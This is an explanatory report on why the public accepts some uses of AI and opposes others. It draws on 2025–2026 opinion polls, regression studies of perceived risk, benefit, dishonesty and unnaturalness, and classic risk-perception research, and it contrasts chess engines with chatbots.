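# Why people accept some uses of AI and oppose others

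## What acceptance means and how much it varies between uses of AI

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on what people use it for. Chess engines, which analyse positions and choose moves, draw little objection. Players check their games with them, and hardly anyone campaigns against them. Chatbots meet far more resistance. About half of American adults do not use them, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of these non-users give worry about their personal information as a major reason, while 45% give distrust of the answers. Chess engines and chatbots both do work that once took a trained mind, so the difference cannot be due simply to a machine doing the work.

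### Acceptability and adoption

An application, or use, of AI is a specific thing people use AI for, such as analysing a chess game or drafting an email. Acceptability is how permissible people judge a use of AI to be, whether or not they use AI that way themselves. Adoption is actual use of a system.

A technology can be widely used even when few people approve of it. Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. They found that 49% used chatbots, but 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 used AI more than older adults did and viewed it more negatively. Someone may use a chatbot because it saves an hour at work and still wish nobody had built it, so the number of users is a poor measure of approval.

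Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, define "acceptance" as willingness to use AI, which is closer to adoption than to acceptability. Pollsters mostly ask what effects people expect from AI or how it makes them feel. Those answers are relevant to acceptability but do not establish it, since a person can expect chatbots to do more harm than good and still think adults should be free to use them.

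This report refers throughout to three kinds of system. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. A chatbot is a generative system that people use by conversing with it. A game-playing program chooses moves in a game, and the term covers chess engines, programs for the board game Go, and computer opponents in video games. A studio that uses AI to make scenery for a video game is using generative AI, not a game-playing program.

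### The general mood in 2026

Americans are on balance negative about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research publication Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys from 2026. Every survey had more negative than positive answers.

Roser included only surveys that use probability samples. In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a source that covers nearly the whole population, such as residential addresses or telephone numbers. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining an online panel open to anyone. Volunteers can differ from everyone else in ways that a pollster cannot see, and some answer carelessly or falsely. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, a fifth of respondents under 30 agreed with the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its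 own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

Random selection does not prevent low response rates. When Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 88% of the panel members it approached took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. Opt-in samples are also not always misleading. YouGov (2026), which used an opt-in panel, found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 16% expected them to be positive. Pew's figures on a similar question a month earlier were 40% and 16%.

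The five surveys in Roser's comparison asked different questions. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and McClain and Park (2026) report the results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover whether AI does more harm than good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the impact people expect AI to have on the United States over ten years. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) summarises an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

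| Source and month of survey (2026) | What people judged | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good to society | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55 | not offered | 34 |
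| Political Wire, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | not offered | 42 |

Offering a middle answer makes a great difference to survey results. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac did not offer a middle answer, and its negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's while its positive share was 25 points higher. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked by telephone about people's own daily lives and Gallup asked online about society. Still, it suggests that many people who would choose a middle answer lean towards AI when they have to pick a side. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than four to one in Gallup's survey and by about one and a half to one in Quinnipiac's, so anyone quoting either ratio as the public's view should include the survey question.

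Pew's question has the same feature. It rotates the order of "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited", so that neither gains from coming first, and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both.

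The same people can answer differently depending on how a question about AI is worded. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought that the costs of AI outweigh the benefits, but only 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% had a favourable one (The Washington Times, 2026). Some people seem to think that a technology's costs outweigh its benefits without disliking it.

At least one poll points the other way. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported that 56% of 2,011 registered voters told the polling company HarrisX in July that they had a favourable view, while 36% had an unfavourable one. The restriction to registered voters cannot explain this, since NBC also polled registered voters, but the recruitment method or the surrounding questions might. The HarrisX result is weak evidence that most Americans like AI when set against five probability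 samples that agree with one another, but it does show how much headline figures can vary between polls.

Concern has grown since 2021, when 37% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. The question is about AI in general, and the averages hide wide variation.

### How far opinion differs between uses

The clearest evidence comes from a survey Pew ran in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas, and people could also say they were not sure. This question measures acceptability more directly than most poll questions do, because it is about what AI should do rather than what people expect to happen.

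| Role for AI | At least a small role (%) | No role at all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74 | 12 |
| Searching for financial crimes, and for fraud in benefits claims | 70 each | 13–15 |
| Developing new medicines | 66 | 18 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61 | 22 |
| Providing mental health support | 46 | 36 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33 | 47 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 27 | 60 |
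| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19 | 66 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11 | 73 |

Support for different uses of AI ranges from 74% to 11% within a single sample, half of which was more concerned than excited about AI in general. A person's overall attitude to AI therefore cannot fully explain which uses they accept. Many people who worry about AI, for example, are content to let it forecast the weather.

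Kennedy and colleagues describe the pattern as openness to AI for heavy data analysis and rejection of it in personal matters. That fits the two ends of the list but describes the middle less well. Support also depends a good deal on the particular task, even within the same sector. In criminal justice, it differs by 28 points between identifying suspects and choosing jurors. In health care, it differs by 20 points between developing medicines and supporting people's mental health.

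"At least a small role" is also a weak measure of support, because it includes people who want AI to have only a small role. No more than 35% wanted AI to have a big role in any use on the list, including weather forecasting. Views differ by education much more on some uses than on others. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 85% saw a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. On matchmaking, majorities at every level of education wanted AI to have no role.

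Pew does not appear to have published a repeat of the ten-role list in 2026. It did repeat the general question, and 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier. Other pollsters' 2026 surveys suggest that the spread between uses persists. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected a negative one. The figures were 22% and 43% for the creative arts, 17% and 48% for mental health, and 6% and 69% for personal privacy and data security. Annenberg asked about some of its 13 areas in the spring and others in the summer, so small differences in rank mean little, but medical research was far ahead of every other area and was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

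Views in the Quinnipiac poll had a similar range. In health care, 45% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 43% expected more good than harm, while in education the figures were 64% and 27%. Military surveillance with AI was favoured by 45% and opposed by 44%, but 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

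Two results concern generative AI more directly. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans viewed businesses that make advertisements with AI negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally. Ipsos (2026) asked people in July whom they would trust to create news reports, with humans, AI, and humans using AI among the possible answers. The share who chose humans alone was 55%, down from 59% a year earlier.

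### Patterns across the research

Biały and colleagues looked for patterns in 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. Their main finding on applications is that people support AI more where they think it adds to human ability, such as when it helps a doctor make a diagnosis. They are more sceptical where AI seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. For example, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both AI and a human.

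The review also divides the influences on opinion into individual ones, such as age, education and values; contextual ones, such as trust in the institution that runs the system; and technical ones, such as how easily people can follow what the system does. Trust in a diagnostic program may thus come partly from trust in the health service around it, so two hospitals could install the same program and meet different reactions.

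*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) is a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It reports that support for AI varies widely by domain and task, and that one influence is perceived fit between agent and task, meaning whether a machine seems the right sort of thing to do the job. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they act are different things, and that most survey questions measure only what people think.

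The evidence in both reviews mostly describes opinion in rich Western countries. GovAI's review draws mainly on North America and Europe, and it notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues collected, 28% covered the United States, far more than any other country. GovAI's review is also not systematic, and it dates from January 2025, before the most recent American polls.

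### The missing evidence on games

Pollsters seldom ask about game-playing programs. Neither Pew's ten roles nor Annenberg's 13 areas include playing or analysing a game. Biały and colleagues sort their 251 studies under headings such as security, health care, art and autonomous vehicles, but none is for games. The comparison between chess engines and chatbots therefore has good data on chatbots but almost none on chess engines.

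Most of what anyone can say about whether people accept game-playing programs is therefore inferred from the fact that people use them and few protest. This inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because adoption can be high even where approval is low. People who don't protest may approve of the programs, but they may also be indifferent or not think of them when someone mentions AI.

Some evidence supports that last possibility. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots accounted for 29% of answers, images and videos for 7%, and generative AI and language models for another 6%. Robots and science fiction made up 8%. No published category covers games, though a few such answers may be among the 16% that Pew classed as "other". So when a pollster asks about "AI", a large share of the public is probably thinking of something generative.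 The negative general figures may in large part reflect opinions of chatbots and similar tools, and we can infer little from them about attitudes to chess engines.

Several explanations could account for the differences between uses, and more than one may apply to the same use. People may oppose uses they expect to cause harm, whether or not anyone has measured that harm, and accept uses they expect to benefit themselves or others. Entertainment value, the enjoyment a technology gives apart from any task it completes, may make people more accepting of a program that plays games. Familiarity, through personal experience or long exposure in daily life, may reduce suspicion. Some objections may not rest on harm. People may find a use unnatural, meaning that it goes against how things ought to be done, or they may turn a dislike into a moral judgement and hold to it even if they assume the use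 is safe and beneficial.

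## How risk, benefit and moral judgements predict acceptance

If people accept uses of AI because of the harm, benefit or unnaturalness they see in them, ratings of those qualities should predict which uses they accept. Two research teams have tested this on dozens of items at once. A German team found that perceived risk and benefit predict almost all the differences in how positively people view possible AI developments. A Swedish team, surveying Americans, found that people also respond to dishonesty and unnaturalness, so risk and benefit alone are not enough. Both teams' equations explain more than 90% of the variance, which is very high for research on opinion, partly because the teams averaged many people's answers before doing the calculation.

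### Regression and variance explained

Regression finds the equation that best predicts one measure from one or more others. An estate agent could use it to predict a flat's price from its floor area and its distance from a station. The equation would start from a constant, add a fixed amount for each square metre and subtract a fixed amount for each kilometre. These amounts are called weights. A weight is the change in the prediction when one measure rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

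Variance explained measures how well the equation predicts prices. Without an equation, the agent's best guess for every flat would be the average price. The squared errors of those guesses add up to the total variation. If the equation's squared errors add up to a tenth of that total, it explains 90% of the variance. At 100%, the equation predicts every price exactly, and at 0% it does no better than guessing the average.

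"Explained" here means "predicted statistically", not "caused". Flats near the station may cost more because of the station, or the railway company may have built the station where rich people already lived. The share of variance explained also depends on the sample. A large share is easier to explain among a mixture of bedsits and mansions than among flats in a single block.

### Risk and benefit in a German survey

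Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people from an online panel that resembled the German population in age, gender and education. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or bring about within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them, so each statement received about 230 ratings.

Respondents rated how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call "value". The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society but dropped the question because the answers were almost the same as those on personal risk. People do not seem to separate personal risk from harm to society, at least in quick ratings like these.

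The researchers then averaged the ratings for each statement and used regression to predict its value:

value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

This equation explains 96.4% of the variance between statements. The table shows how it does on eight of them, with all figures rounded.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Predicted value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
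| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 21 | 24 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | 34 | −6 | 26 | 23 | 18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 14 | 16 |
| independently drives cars | 69 | 36 | 22 | −1 | 4 |
| creates valuable works of art that are traded for money | 15 | −11 | −38 | −20 | −16 |
| independently writes news | 56 | 50 | −4 | −27 | −23 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −31 | −52 | −50 |
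| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −52 | −66 |

A one-point difference in perceived benefit predicts a larger difference in acceptance than a one-point difference in perceived risk. This is why people can view medical diagnosis by AI positively even though they think it somewhat risky. Uses of AI that seem riskier also usually seem less useful.

The value people placed on a development was not significantly related to how likely they thought it was. Self-driving cars and misuse by criminals were both among the most expected developments, but self-driving cars had a value near zero and criminal misuse had the lowest value of all. Expecting a use of AI does not seem to make people view it more favourably.

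Only the statement that AI will be humorous seemed less risky than the one about AI art, and only the statement that AI will decide about our death seemed less useful. The Germans in this survey disliked the idea of AI art mainly because they saw no point in it, and fear had little to do with it. However, the statement is about art that sells for money, so people may have thought of the art market instead of pictures that anyone can make at home.

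The 96.4% figure should be treated with some caution, partly because it concerns value, which is not the same as acceptability. Many of the statements also describe consequences of AI rather than uses of it, and some have a benefit or a harm built into their wording. Almost anyone would call it useful and positive for AI to improve our health, and risky and negative for criminals to misuse it. When a list includes many such statements, risk and benefit can easily predict value. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics may have biased the results.

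### Experts and Chinese respondents

To see whether experts weigh risk and benefit as the public does, the same team put the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35), more benefit (15 against −5) and a less negative overall value (−4 against −20). The gaps were much larger for some uses. Experts gave self-driving cars a value of 50, while the public gave them 4. For letting AI decide on medical treatments, the values were 39 and −15.

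The paper concludes that experts also give risk less weight relative to benefit, but the evidence for this depends on whether the regression compares people or statements. Comparing people helps explain why some respondents are more positive than others across everything they rate. In this comparison, the weight of risk was −0.195 among experts and −0.361 among the public, so seeing more risk was less strongly linked to a negative view of AI among experts. Comparing statements helps explain why people view some developments more positively than others, which is closer to the question of why they accept some uses and oppose others. In this comparison, the weights of risk were nearly identical, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public, and the weight of benefit was somewhat higher among experts, at 0.795 against 0.710.

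Experts, then, seem to rate an application lower when they see it as risky, by about as much as everyone else does, but they see fewer applications as risky. The expert sample was small and not random. The team emailed about 450 researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on, and 77 of the 119 who took part were in Germany.

The comparison with China rests on weaker data. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. They recruited the participants through their own social networks, and most were young and highly educated. The Chinese respondents rated the statements' value at about 20 on average, and the Germans at about −12. Even when a statement seemed neither risky nor useful, the equations predicted a mildly positive value in China and a mildly negative one in Germany.

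| Group | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variance explained between statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | −0.504 | +0.710 | 96 |
| AI experts (119) | −0.483 | +0.795 | 92 |
| Small German sample (52) | −0.337 | +0.715 | 84 |
| Small Chinese sample (60) | −0.463 | +0.484 | 63 |

Brauner and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference, with Germans stressing benefit and Chinese respondents balancing it against risk. But the two German samples differ by 0.17 on the weight of risk, more than the 0.13 gap between the small German sample and the Chinese one. The latter two differ more on the weight of benefit, by 0.23, but with samples this small the margin of error is about the same size. Each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country. In the small German sample, everyone who rated the statement that AI will know their secrets gave it the lowest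 possible score, whereas it scored −46 in the large survey.

The lower share of variance explained in China may mean that something besides risk and benefit matters there. The researchers suggest trust in government, which they did not measure. Part of the reason may be that the Chinese respondents rated most statements as neutral or useful, which left less variation in benefit to predict acceptance from.

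### Five moral qualities in an American survey

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked people directly how acceptable they found particular decisions about AI. They recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 589 after removing careless or suspicious responses. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation, but it was opt-in.

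The list has 100 items. Forty are things a person might do with AI, such as asking it for dietary advice, and 40 are things an organisation might do, such as using it to draw up work schedules. The remaining 20 are ways of treating an AI system, such as thanking it, lying to it or shutting it down. Each respondent rated 12 items, and each item received about 70 ratings.

After reporting their experience of each item, respondents ticked which of five descriptions applied to it: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. The team had chosen these five because they were the best predictors among 12 possible moral considerations tested in a pilot survey of 120 people. Respondents then rated each item from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the three highest-rated items and the two lowest, with a romantic relationship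 for comparison.

| Item | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky (%) | Beneficial (%) | Dishonest (%) | Unnatural (%) | Reduces accountability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Using AI for office tasks such as drafting emails | 5.88 | 15 | 76 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Using AI to order groceries automatically | 5.74 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 |
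| Letting AI decide on launching conventional weapons | 1.34 | 97 | 11 | 34 | 64 | 64 |
| Letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |

People found the robot relationship and the weapons highly unacceptable, but for different reasons. Nearly everyone thought the weapons were risky. Fewer than half thought the relationship was risky, but nearly everyone thought it was unnatural.

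An equation with five predictors can fit 100 items partly by luck, so Eriksson and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one item aside, fitted the equation to the other 99, used it to predict the acceptability rating of the item they had set aside, and repeated this for all 100 items. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in acceptability. Before collecting the data, the team had set 50% as the threshold for success.

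With risk and benefit as the only predictors, the figure fell to 69.6%. Risk and benefit therefore account for most of it, but dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability add about 22 points. For example, only 19% of respondents thought using AI to make a dating profile more attractive was risky, and 48% saw a benefit. But 84% thought it dishonest, and its acceptability was 3.23, below the neutral point of 4.

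This seems to conflict with the German finding that risk and benefit explain nearly everything. The results probably differ because the researchers asked different questions. Asking whether a development would be good or bad for someone is close to asking about its risks and benefits. People asked whether an action is acceptable can also answer that it is wrong even though it does no harm.

### The equation for personal uses

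Eriksson and colleagues also worked out a separate equation for each of the three kinds of item. For the 40 personal uses it is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality is the share of respondents who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For automatic grocery orders, the shares are 0.16 for risk, 0.80 for benefit, 0 for dishonesty, 0.06 for unnaturalness and 0.20 for reduced accountability. Multiplying each share by its weight gives:

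3.90 − 0.17 + 2.18 − 0 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 5.79

The actual rating was 5.74. For a romantic relationship with an AI robot, the shares are 0.42, 0.11, 0.26, 0.97 and 0.12:

3.90 − 0.44 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 1.54 − 0.01 = 1.91

The actual rating was 1.89. The two predictions are 3.89 points apart. Benefit accounts for 1.88 points of that difference and unnaturalness for 1.45, while dishonesty and risk contribute about 0.3 each and reduced accountability almost nothing. According to the equation, people object to robot romance mainly because they see little benefit in it and find it unnatural.

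Other personal uses show how the qualities can offset each other.

| Personal use | Risky (%) | Beneficial (%) | Dishonest (%) | Unnatural (%) | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving one's writing style in all personal messages | 13 | 75 | 20 | 18 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| Relying on AI to manage personal finances | 79 | 44 | 1 | 7 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 37 | 62 | 4 | 58 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
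| Relying on an AI psychologist as the main source of support | 81 | 35 | 4 | 42 | 3.26 | 3.14 |
| Improving one's appearance live in video calls | 19 | 36 | 72 | 62 | 2.85 | 3.39 |

Respondents thought managing money with AI was far riskier than a robot romance, but still rated it more acceptable than not. People might seek either emotional support or psychological care from a chatbot, yet the acceptability ratings for the two were more than a point apart. Respondents thought the AI psychologist was much riskier and less beneficial, although fewer of them thought it unnatural. The equation is less accurate for video calls, which people accepted more than it predicts.

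The researchers worked out the equation from the same 40 uses, which makes these close matches less impressive. The 91.4% figure comes from a stricter test, but of a single equation for all 100 items.

### The equation for organisations

When an organisation uses AI, dishonesty and unnaturalness have larger negative weights, at −2.27 and −2.62. The weight of benefit falls from 2.72 to 1.05, and with only 40 items it could be zero. The weight of reduced accountability goes from −0.11, which is also too small to tell apart from zero, to −0.99. For instance, 68% of respondents thought that companies letting AI make hiring decisions without human review reduced accountability, which lowers the predicted rating by about 0.7 points, to 2.72. The actual rating was 2.73.

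This difference makes sense because someone who lets AI order the groceries mostly answers only to themselves, while a rejected job applicant may want to know who made the decision and how to challenge it. It also fits Biały and colleagues' finding that human accountability and control are consistently among the most important influences on attitudes to AI in areas such as health care, public administration and autonomous vehicles. In those areas, institutions or manufacturers make most of the decisions, rather than the people affected.

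People may care more about having a human in control of AI than about having someone to hold accountable afterwards, though. When Brauner and colleagues asked Germans to choose the single most important aim for governing AI, 45% chose human control and supervision and fewer than 5% chose accountability.

### How far the results can be trusted

The first problem is that the equations predict average ratings, which don't show how much people disagree. An average of 4 could mean that everyone is neutral, or that half the respondents strongly approve and half strongly object. In the American study, only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the items. The rest came from differences between people and from chance. The equation explained 91.4% of the variance between items, which is only about a third of the variance in individual ratings. It is good at predicting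 which uses the public as a whole will accept, but much less good at predicting what a particular person will think of a particular use.

Another problem is that the same respondents ticked the qualities of each use and then rated its acceptability in the same survey. Someone who already disliked the idea of a robot nanny might tick "risky" and "unnatural" to be consistent. The ticks would then be another way of expressing disapproval and could not explain it.

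Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by splitting each item's respondents into those who found it acceptable and those who did not. They calculated how often each group ticked each quality and gave the two groups equal weight, so that an item with many opponents would not score higher on risk just because opponents tick "risky" more readily. With these figures, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance, about half the original result.

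This check may be too strict. If people reject a use because they think it is dangerous, giving its few supporters the same weight as its many opponents hides part of the effect that the researchers are looking for. A very unpopular use also has too few supporters for their ticks to be a reliable measure. The qualities probably predict between 46.6% and 91.4% of the variance, but the study cannot narrow this range. Asking one group about the qualities and a separate group about acceptability would be a better test.

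Supporters and opponents largely agreed about which items were riskier, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlations for reduced accountability, dishonesty and unnaturalness were between 0.55 and 0.66. The two groups agreed much less about which items were more beneficial, with a correlation of 0.20. Benefit has the largest weight in the equation for personal uses, but it is also the rating most likely to just reflect whether people like the use. The conclusion that people accept AI where they see a benefit is therefore less secure than the equation makes it seem.

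The qualities also overlap. Items that many people called unnatural tended to be ones that few called beneficial, with a correlation of −0.62. This overlap makes it hard to separate their effects with regression. The robot romance's low rating may be due more to unnaturalness and less to lack of benefit than the calculation suggests, or the reverse.

The German survey has the same weakness, because each person rated the risk, benefit and value of a statement together. Brauner and colleagues do not report a check like the American one.

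Neither study can show which judgement comes first. People may reject a use because they think it is risky, or they may reject it first and then look for risks to justify their reaction. A general feeling about AI companies could also produce both judgements. Finding out would require an experiment that changes how risky people believe a use is and then measures whether they find it more or less acceptable.

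### What the equations imply for games

The American study includes no games among its 40 personal uses, its organisational items or its ways of treating AI. The closest item is relying on AI to choose all of one's news, entertainment and social media, which had an acceptability of 4.86. The German list has no games either, but it includes AI deciding our leisure activities, with a value of −17.

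The equation for personal uses has a constant of 3.90, so a use that nobody thought beneficial, risky, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability would have a predicted rating just below neutral. If people find chess engines clearly acceptable, the equation therefore implies that they see some benefit in them, not just an absence of harm. This is only a rough guide, because no personal use on the list was close to zero on all five qualities.

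If half of respondents saw a benefit in using a chess engine to check their own games, 10% thought it unnatural, and 5% ticked each of the other three qualities, the predicted rating would be about 5.0. If the same engine secretly helped someone during a game against another person, and 90% called this dishonest and only 20% saw a benefit, the predicted rating would fall to about 3.2. These percentages are invented to illustrate how the same program could be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another.

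The five qualities also don't include one specifically about enjoyment. A respondent who plays against a computer for fun might tick "creates benefit to someone" or might think the phrase refers only to practical help. If many people read it the second way, the equation would underestimate how acceptable they find games.

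## Perceived harm from chatbots, generative systems and game-playing programs

Respondents in the American study could tick "risky" for a use of AI, but that answer did not show what kind of danger they had in mind. Research on older technologies suggests that the kind of danger matters a great deal. People tend to object more to a danger they did not choose, cannot control or think could kill many people at once. The dangers of a general chatbot have more of these features than those of a chess engine, though almost all the evidence on chess engines is indirect.

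### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to measure how much danger society accepts in return for a benefit. He used accident records to infer which risks people were prepared to take, rather than asking them, because he assumed that society had reached acceptable balances by trial and error. Researchers call this method revealed preference.

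Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give skiing as an example of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an involuntary one. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

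Other writers often repeated these figures without Starr's qualifications, but the figures rested on little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own numbers. For voluntary activities, doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5 instead of eight. For involuntary activities, it multiplied the risk by about 64, but that curve had only three points: motor vehicles, commercial flights and electric power. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk could hold at every level of benefit. The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100.

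They called any numerical ratio speculative but agreed that choice and personal control seem important to whether people accept a risk.

Inferring approval of chess engines from their use has the same weakness as Starr's method. Car travel became more common as it became safer, and Starr took this as evidence of how much risk society would accept. Otway and Cohen pointed out that real disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so car travel may have grown because more people could afford cars.

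### Dread and unknown risk

Asking people directly avoids this problem. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery and handguns. Some judged the benefits to society and others the risk of death. Everyone then said whether each current risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

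They also rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far skill or care can prevent the harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

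Many of these ratings were correlated. For instance, people tended to think that the risks they saw as voluntary were also controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings.

These became known as dread risk and unknown risk, the two axes of Slovic's 1987 map of hazards. By then, dread risk covered lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, gut fear and an uneven distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. On maps of this kind, genetic engineering was high on both dimensions, microwave ovens were high only on unknown risk, coal mining was high only on dread risk, and bicycles were low on both.

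According to Slovic and colleagues, dread mattered most to the public. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts seemed to judge a hazard's risk mainly by how many deaths they expected it to cause in a year.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, and the same two dimensions appeared. The table gives average ratings for five of the items. For perceived risk, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion.

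| Item | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food colouring | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Commercial flights | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 77 |

People thought motor vehicles were riskier than commercial flights but dreaded flights more. They can apparently recognise that one technology kills more people and still fear another more, perhaps because passengers have no control over an aeroplane and a crash can kill everyone at once.

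In the replication, items high on the unknown dimension had lower perceived risk, and well-understood dangers such as handguns and smoking were rated among the riskiest. These results do not support the idea that people think a technology is more dangerous just because it is poorly understood. If people fear chatbots, novelty alone is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

The two dimensions also explained 60% of the variance in perceived risk, but only 21% of the variance in the level of risk people found acceptable. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greater, but in 2013 there was no significant link. The 2013 answers are hard to trust because one group's average implied that skiing would have to be about 12 times safer to be acceptable, while smoking was already safe enough. Some participants may have misunderstood the question.

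### Why a few deaths can matter so much

A lack of understanding seems to matter more once something has gone wrong. Slovic and colleagues described ten invented accidents to 21 women. The women's ratings of the suffering caused depended on how many people had died, but their ratings of how worrying the accident was, and how much effort should go into preventing another, depended more on what it revealed about future danger. For example, a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new model of car reveals a danger in every car of that model, while a bus skidding on ice reveals little that people did not already know.

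The researchers then asked 78 students, for each of 30 hazards, how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. Their answers correlated at 0.58 with the dread dimension and 0.71 with the unknown dimension. Together, the two dimensions predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.92.

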